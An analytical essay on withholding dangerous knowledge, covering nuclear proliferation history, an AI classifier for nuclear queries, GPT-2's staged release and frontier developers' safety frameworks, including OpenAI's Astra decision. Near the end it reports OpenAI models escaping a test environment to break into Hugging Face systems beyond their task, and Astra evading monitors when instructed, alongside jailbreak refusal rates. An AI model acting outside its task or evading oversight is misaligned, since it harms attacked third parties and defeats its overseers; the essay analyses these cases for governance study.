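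Zhang and Henderson consider it very likely that courts would hold such a model's output to violate the act. This seems too confident. The act requires an intent to injure the United States or a reason to believe that the data will be used that way. They suggest that developers' own public warnings about nuclear risks could establish such a reason, which would unfortunately penalise developers for their candour. However, how far the law covers private work is no clearer than it was in the 1960s, and Warren's decision does not bind other courts. Their practical proposal is easier to accept. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for evaluating models, because informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones.

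Anthropic has relied on this kind of informal cooperation with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that permitted sharing.

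Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share the underlying secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

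These figures are encouraging but are little guide to how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary use. Together they imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas few real conversations are. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a good chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, yet it would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million.

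By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. It raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging conversations in which people were only discussing them. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous requests without knowing that it was running. Anthropic has published no error rates for real conversations, and it would be hard to calculate how many dangerous ones the classifier misses.

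The arrangement gets around the law's main obstacle, since Anthropic can look for dangerous questions without knowing the answers. But the company has to trust that the NNSA's list is complete, and the public has to trust both Anthropic and the NNSA. Other developers may find out more than the public does, because Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The Forum says in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that it will publish material on nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it, because publication could be hazardous.

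### Whether AI makes the bomb more accessible

The most systematic assessment of AI's contribution to nuclear weapons, *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), relies on expert judgement. In this year-long study, with funding from the US Defense Department, the researchers interviewed and surveyed specialists, and held a workshop with some of them, to assess how AI might affect each stage of developing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. They concluded that AI had brought evolution but not yet a revolution, and summed up its effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI may help an existing programme work faster, for example by improving the 3D printing of specialised parts, but a newcomer still needs the materials, facilities and skilled staff.

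Bajema and Zarka relied on experts because there are few historical cases or data, and they favoured people who advise governments. Such people know the physical obstacles well but may be slower to notice changes in AI. The study also dates from September 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the other models of 2026. Part of its reasoning is that AI needs large amounts of relevant data to be useful, and data on nuclear weapons are scarce. That scarcity is only limited reassurance, because Dobson and Selden worked out their design using general physics and a library. A model that reasons as well as they did could presumably do the same in much less than three years.

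The finding about access is more robust because it depends mainly on materials, which no chatbot can supply. Designing a bomb faster would mostly help people who already have fissile material or expect to get it soon.

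## The spread of civil nuclear technology

Obtaining fissile material has been the main obstacle to building a bomb, but the equipment that produces it is also used for nuclear power. From 1953 the United States gave reactors, training and information to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Governments then had to decide what to share, on what conditions, and how to respond if a country broke its promise.

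### Enrichment and reprocessing

A country can obtain fissile material by enriching uranium or by making plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb-makers want about 90 per cent. The same plant can supply both, and enriching uranium for a power station is already most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant starting with 1,000 atoms has to remove about 825 of the others to reach 4 per cent, but only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. In declassified records collected by Burr (2015), an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1960 that switching a plant from fuel to weapons meant "changing the plumbing".

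Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can then go into new fuel or into a bomb. A country that runs reactors on imported fuel, and neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses used fuel, has no bomb material ready for use. Most disputes over civil nuclear technology have therefore been about enrichment and reprocessing.

In 1946 a US State Department report described civil and military nuclear development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent" (Peter Lavoy, *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, Arms Control Association, 2003). The report proposed an international authority to manage nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected a modified version of the plan, and Congress chose secrecy.

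### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower changed course in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) to the United Nations. He proposed that governments give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. He also warned that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually acquire the means to make nuclear weapons. According to Lavoy, a more immediate motive was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer its own nuclear help, and American officials feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world.

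Congress changed the law in August 1954 to let American companies export nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Within a year of the speech, the government was training foreign scientists and had declassified hundreds of studies. It signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries.

The largest release of information came in August 1955 at a United Nations conference in Geneva. The IAEA's *The Geneva Conference* counts 1,067 papers from 38 governments. According to *Industrial Use of Atom*, a newspaper report from that month, the Americans brought an encyclopaedia of their experimental work, with details of six types of reactor, and published prices for enriched uranium and heavy water. The Soviet delegates unexpectedly released detailed measurements of fission. The headline of the N.Z. Press Association's report, *Soviet Reveals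 Its A-Bomb Secrets*, was misleading, because measurements of how atoms split are far from a bomb design.

Bomb designs and American methods of enrichment stayed secret, so the IAEA's later statement that the conference laid bare almost all the secrets of nuclear technology is too sweeping. According to *A Plutonium Primer* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2004), the United States and France did declassify information about reprocessing in the 1950s, but the engineering was still so difficult that almost every country that tried to make a plutonium bomb sought foreign help.

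The programme also exported fissile material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries, and the Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons under a similar scheme.

Enthusiasm and rivalry weakened the conditions on nuclear exports. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". American rules normally required customers to return used fuel for processing and to accept inspections, but Lavoy finds that officials did not enforce them strictly and that other suppliers were laxer still. About fifty years later, according to *The Nuclear Power Bargain* in Issues in Science and Technology, 441 nuclear plants supplied 16 per cent of the world's electricity, a large benefit but well short of what Strauss had predicted.

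### CIRUS and the 1974 test

Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, which became the best-known failure of this bargain. The "US" in the name stands for the United States, which sold India the heavy water. *Exporting Disaster*, a history of Canadian reactor sales, puts the reactor's cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as foreign aid. The reactor started up in July 1960. Engineers already knew that heavy-water reactors produced plutonium efficiently.

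In September 1955 Isidor Rabi warned the State Department that without effective international controls even India would start making weapons once it had some plutonium. Rabi had argued over secrecy with Szilard in 1939 and now chaired the Commission's advisory committee. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, had already asked the Americans for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions and for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called more or less an insult to India's peaceful intentions. The United States turned down both requests, yet according to Lavoy its officials never suspected that Bhabha wanted weapons. They were anxious to keep India from moving closer to the Soviet Union and China.

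The contracts for CIRUS relied almost entirely on India's word. Dawn reports that Canada and the United States both stipulated peaceful use, but that IAEA inspections did not yet exist when Canada sold the reactor. Records published by the National Security Archive show that India insisted on being free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, which it said included explosives. This position had some basis, since American and Soviet engineers were then studying nuclear explosions for digging and mining. But the same devices could also be used as weapons, and American officials considered India's plans "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability.

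In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test peaceful. India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design, according to a report by Cirincione that Dawn covered in 2006. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take the reactor back. India ran it until 2010 and used it to produce much of the plutonium for its weapons.

Leonard Weiss, a former US Senate official who worked on proliferation, argued in *Atoms for Peace* (2003) that the programme had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. Lavoy agrees but considers this account incomplete, because the programme also created the IAEA and the practice of inspecting exported technology. Lavoy is right that customers accepted inspectors partly because they wanted the technology. However, India's case supports Weiss, since India got a reactor without inspectors.

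### The treaty and the suppliers' group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned the bargain into a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their civil nuclear programmes to IAEA inspectors, who check that nobody has diverted material. In return they can expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs for the time being. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so India's 1974 test broke its promises to its suppliers but did not violate the treaty.

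After the test, the United States, Canada and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules, so that a customer refused by one country could not simply buy from another. In *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005), Paul Leventhal, a campaigner against proliferation, argued that without the CIRUS reactor the United States would not have passed a law requiring customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, rather than just the imported ones. The suppliers later adopted the same condition, which became the group's most important rule.

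The suppliers also became much more reluctant to sell reprocessing plants. NB Media Co-op's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024) credits the group with helping to ensure that no country without nuclear weapons has received reprocessing technology since. The United States gave up reprocessing its own civil fuel in the 1970s to set an example. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explains in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that this restraint lasted because reprocessing made almost no economic sense, so a country lost little by going without it.

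Governments tried to limit plutonium by encouraging reactors that produce little of the kind weapons designers prefer, but these reactors run on enriched uranium. Their owners depended on the United States or the Soviet Union for fuel, which gave them a legitimate reason to want their own enrichment plants.

### The centrifuge and a late attempt at secrecy

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant connects many of them in chains. The Manhattan Project favoured centrifuges at first, and in 1941 it gave them nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers. But the machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944.

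Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck solved the centrifuge's mechanical problems as prisoners in the Soviet Union and had a working design by 1953. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, calls their improvements clever but hardly revolutionary and stresses that they needed no special materials. The Soviets released Zippe in 1956, and he spent part of 1958 and 1959 rebuilding the machine at the University of Virginia under a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission considered its own centrifuge research secret but let his reports out, partly because it doubted the design's potential and partly because classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient.

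The Atomic Energy Commission soon changed its mind. In February 1960 its research director told other agencies that 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant able to supply about ten bombs a year. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, and Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to join the United States in classifying new centrifuge work.

Burr's documents show that many of the people involved doubted this would succeed. British experts thought the published research might already be enough for an inefficient plant that could make bomb material. The West Germans feared that secrecy would look like a hidden weapons programme, which treaties forbade them to have. In Congress, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the technology could be if the Russians knew it. McCone admitted that controlling it might be almost impossible but said it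 was "worth trying". The Dutch scientist Jacob Kistemaker gave the best argument for trying when he pointed out that the Germans had published a great deal of theory but not their practical know-how.

All four governments had agreed by early 1961. But the negotiations had leaked to a trade publication, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported the cheap new route to a bomb on their front pages. The officials' efforts to hide the technology had drawn attention to it, a clear case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

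Nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes within a decade, according to Kemp's chapter, and nearly all the new programmes used Zippe's published reports. The agreement came too late to stop the basic centrifuge design from spreading, but it may have protected later and better designs until someone stole them.

### Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked on Urenco's centrifuges for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, British, Dutch and German companies had founded Urenco in 1971 to sell enrichment services. In 1975, the year after India's nuclear test, Khan took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers to Pakistan. His organisation then bought equipment through front companies and willing engineers in Europe and Canada. Many items also had ordinary industrial uses, which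 made them harder for customs officers to stop.

Khan later turned the buying network into a selling one. He supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea, and offered centrifuge technology to Iraq and Syria. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* explains that this posed a new kind of problem because the centrifuge is well suited to making a first bomb but is also the most economical way to make reactor fuel. Governments could therefore hardly ask everyone to give it up.

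How much Khan helped is disputed. Burr gives him a central role in Pakistan's enrichment programme. Kemp thinks he probably slowed it down, because the stolen design was hard to build and the drawings lacked important specifications. Pakistani engineers had to make compromises that removed the machine's supposed advantages. Kemp's claim depends on what they would have achieved with a simpler design, which nobody can know, and Khan also brought contacts and equipment. The claim is more convincing for Khan's customers, who received the same troublesome design with incomplete instructions.

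They also ran a greater risk of discovery, because intelligence agencies were watching Khan. Libya's programme escaped notice for about sixteen years, but much of what American intelligence learned about it concerned Libya's purchases rather than its work at home. Export controls can therefore be useful even when they fail to block a sale, because they push buyers into a market that spies can watch.

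### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concluded from the history of 20 countries that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He was testing the impression, left by Khan's fame, that the centrifuge spread mainly through theft and smuggling. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, which counts 21 programmes, he also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries.

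Fourteen of the 20 countries developed centrifuges good enough to enrich uranium for weapons without foreign assistance. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers typically built prototypes in one to two years. Where Kemp could establish the dates, programmes took an average of 25 months to reach a design ready for mass production, with a standard deviation of 11 months. The American and British teams that started in 1960 knew almost nothing about centrifuges at first, never had more than 15 technical staff, and finished in about 15 months. The Australian team, which was the slowest, started with three people, never had more than six, and took almost six years to get a chain of machines working.

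The scale of enrichment had also shrunk. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison with the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria.

Kemp concludes that controls on supply weaken with time because the technology stays the same while countries' industrial abilities grow. Export rules can restrict specialised parts, but basic centrifuges need few of them. Broader rules can stop the sale of any item that might help a weapons programme, but only if officials know that the programme exists, and they have a poor record of detecting such programmes. For example, the Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it about 34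 years later.

His sample consists only of countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so it shows how little effort success can take but not how often other countries would fail. Many of the early programmes were also in rich industrial countries such as Sweden and Japan. Kemp answers that modern tools and publications make the work easier than it was then. The governments of the United States and Britain reached similar conclusions in secret studies. Kemp's strongest claim, that almost any state could acquire centrifuges, is still a forecast for most states.

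Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers them useful against advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and against countries that are bad at organising research, such as Libya and Iraq. A government that cannot run an engineering programme well depends more on what it can buy.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Forecasters wrongly expected most countries that could build a bomb to do so, but they were not far off about how many could. The Commission estimated in 1960 that 20 countries were within reach of a centrifuge plant, which happens to be the same number as in Kemp's study.

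Many governments did not want a bomb enough to build one. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of weapons and seemed satisfied with the ability to make them later. Englert (2014) lists the usual explanations for wanting a bomb as security, domestic politics and prestige. A government with no serious enemy and little to gain at home had good reasons to save its money, even if nobody withheld the technology from it.

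Alliances also reduced demand for nuclear weapons. Taiwan and South Korea both started weapons programmes but gave them up under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. The United States threatened to withdraw protection or trade, so the pressure would have worked even if the technology had been freely available. The United States had much less influence over Pakistan and Iran, and pressure failed there.

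The treaty's effect is harder to isolate, because governments that never wanted a bomb gave up little by signing. It probably helped by reassuring governments that their neighbours had made the same promise, and by making it more shameful to be caught with a secret programme. But part of its appeal depends on control of technology, because the reward for joining is worth less to a country that can build what it needs itself.

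Inspections depend on access to buildings and records, not on secrecy about how the equipment works. Lavoy credits them, along with regulated trade, with helping to detect and defeat military programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. But inspectors did not discover Iraq's centrifuge work until after the 1991 Gulf War, and inspections are least useful against plants that nobody suspects exist. Suppliers helped extend inspections by making them a condition of sale, but this works only while customers need to buy.

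Cost is the explanation that depends most on withholding. When enrichment required a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge, few governments could consider it, and secrecy about the methods added to the expense. The centrifuge removed much of that barrier. Export controls still delayed Pakistan by obstructing its purchases, but they did not stop it.

The timing suggests that whether governments wanted a bomb mattered more than whether they could get the technology. Kemp writes that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, yet only India, Pakistan and South Africa became able to explode a nuclear device then, and South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Withholding technology made the most difference to governments that wanted a bomb but lacked the engineers to make one. Libya, for example, spent years buying centrifuge parts without getting close to a bomb, and in 2003 it gave up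 the programme in exchange for sanctions relief and better relations with the West.

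## GPT-2 and the developers' release rules

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to release, whereas governments decided which countries could buy reactors and centrifuges. The first such decision by a developer to attract wide attention came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. Developers have since written down their rules for these decisions, and some laws now require them to.

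### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 worked by predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper describing the model and released a version with 124 million weights, about a twelfth as many as the full model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the training text.

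OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2: one with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse, let outside researchers study the larger versions, and worked on software to detect machine-written text.

Other people could build the model too. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion weights. They followed the design in OpenAI's paper, collected web pages similar to OpenAI's, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise generated text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy in June but decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI and others. As with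 Szilard's plan in 1939, persuading one person to hold back was not enough. OpenAI's lead lasted just over six months, so withholding its full model for another eleven weeks can have protected very little.

In November OpenAI reported that it had found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August. Releasing the full model therefore added little risk of deception. However, a group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that people could adapt GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

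### Whether OpenAI overstated the danger

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work. GPT-2's text often drifted off topic or contradicted itself within a few paragraphs, and propagandists could already hire people who wrote better.

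The November findings mostly support the critics. OpenAI could not observe private use, and only a small circle had the full model for the first six months, so withholding it might partly explain the lack of misuse. But no wave of fake news followed the Brown graduates' copy either. The worry was reasonable but premature, since by 2025 OpenAI was investigating influence operations that used its later products.

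OpenAI defended withholding GPT-2 as a way to establish a practice before anyone needed it. In its February announcement, it called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, but it expected that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish. Practising on a model that may not be dangerous makes some sense, since a developer that waits can still publish later, but after a false alarm people may not believe the next warning.

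The practice survived in a different form when OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers in 2020. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues report that even this release probably helped similar models spread, because it attracted publicity and revealed technical insights. In 2023 they recommended that developers set up review boards for catastrophic risk and answer a standard set of questions before publishing anything. They also suggested storing withheld findings in private archives that record the date, much as Breit's committee had preserved the original dates of papers on fission.

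### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 and Meta in 2025. Each company names a few kinds of severe harm, sets capability thresholds for them, and states what it will do when a model crosses one.

| Developer and version | Areas covered | What crossing a threshold requires | Who decides |
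|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Protections set for each threshold, and a published assessment of the risk | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
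| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI systems that resist control | Stronger security for the weights, and an approved argument that release is safe | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | At "High", no release until safeguards reduce the risk; at "Critical", a halt to development | Senior leaders |

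Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) have nearly the same threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can substantially help someone with only basic technical training. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. Meta separated its levels differently, classing a model as High if it gave significant help towards a catastrophe and Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to cause one.

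Anthropic and OpenAI both set numerical thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If models normally became 9 times better in a year, they would have to become 9 × 9 = 81 times better in a year for the pace to double. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a larger speedup, with a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace sustained for several months.

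OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some dangers against the technology of a fixed year. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because each new model adds little to the one before, and the baseline does not shift as models improve.

The lists have gaps. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and it states that its policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also dropped persuasion. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts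 at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Developers begin with tests they can run quickly on every new model. OpenAI sets a threshold score in advance for each automated test and may follow up with outside experts or laboratory studies when a model exceeds it. The company tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it may also retrain the model as a malicious user would. Google DeepMind set its alert scores so that a model would trigger them before reaching the dangerous level. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts try to get help with biological weapons and ran trials to measure how much the model helped people with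 laboratory protocols. To judge whether the model could automate research, the company gave it research tasks, surveyed staff and tracked how fast successive models were improving.

The people who weigh these results work for the company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. There is also some doubt about who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

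### Anthropic's change to risk reports

Anthropic's early policy was stricter than its present one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level. If the company could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

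Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

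The policy now has two lists of measures for each threshold. Anthropic expects to carry out the first whatever other companies do. The second contains its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The lists differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing filters and security to cover more kinds of dangerous request. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not trick the model into helping or steal its weights. Anthropic is prepared to run the added risk of doing less than it recommends as long as its competitors run it too.

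In place of fixed levels, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports. In each one, it must assess together what the models can do, how people might use them to cause a catastrophe, and how well the protections work, and then explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain publicly how that model changes the assessment. For the most capable models, it plans to have at least one outside expert review the report. Separate Frontier Safety Roadmaps list improvements to its protections that Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

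Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed in this way. In the model's *System Card* (2026), its main safety document, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It found that the model was improving faster than the previous trend but attributed this to causes other than automated research. It therefore concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model had not crossed that threshold. Anthropic could state this doubt in a report, but not under a rule with fixed levels, which allows only a yes or a no.

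Anthropic also has a practical case for the change, since it admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But the great advantage of the old commitment was that outsiders could tell whether the company had kept it. Showing that a company was wrong to think a model's benefits justified the risk is much harder. The policy is also easy to change. Anthropic (2026) called it voluntary when announcing version 3.0, and by 8 July the company had issued four more versions.

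### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's decision on its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how a company applies a threshold. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

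OpenAI already had reason to worry. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how other OpenAI models escaped a test environment during trials of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved its security.

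Early tests of Astra gave such strong results that on 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. This uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to stop any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a program that acts on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

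Meanwhile OpenAI gathered more evidence, which it published on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

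OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, both against malicious users and against the model acting without permission. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and Sol 59 per cent. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted systems outside its task in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring, and limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

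OpenAI's evidence that Astra was dangerous is better than its evidence that the safeguards work, because testers can see directly whether an attack takes over a computer. The model refused 91.5 per cent of attempts, so about one in twelve got past its own training, and the public has to trust that the filters catch enough of those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

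The framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, had already objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document wasn't much of a commitment. Astra's release supports that objection. The threshold determined when OpenAI had to act, and OpenAI did so at considerable cost, but the framework left the company free to decide when it had done enough.

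The framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it released Astra. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new practices on 28 September. It had instead set out its requirements for Astra in public announcements, and work that met the new security rules had continued. OpenAI could argue that those rules were the missing specification, but it wrote them while the model was waiting for release, which setting thresholds in advance is meant to avoid.

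### If a competitor releases first

OpenAI may lower its standards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

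These conditions are fairly demanding, and the public announcement would at least let people object. A less conspicuous provision may matter more, because it lets a competitor's carelessness influence an ordinary release decision without any formal change to the rules. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, although OpenAI measures a model's abilities against the tools of 2021.

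Anthropic instead starts from its own, more modest list of measures and will try to meet the industry recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Google DeepMind similarly wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's definition of Critical had a comparable effect, because a model cannot "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if another available model would do just as well.

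The argument for such clauses is that withholding a model achieves little once an equivalent one is available, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. The danger is that each company can use another as an excuse to lower its standards. A developer that expects its rivals to do so has less reason to maintain its own standards, and OpenAI's promise to stay somewhat safer than the other company only slows the decline. The clauses are easier to defend when an equivalent model is already public than when a company only expects one soon.

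### What binds developers from outside

Three sets of rules now apply to the largest developers: a White House accord, a California law and the European Union's AI Act. Only the AI Act lets officials take a model off the market.

Leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the accord gives nobody the authority to stop a release, even if an auditor finds that a company's controls are weak.

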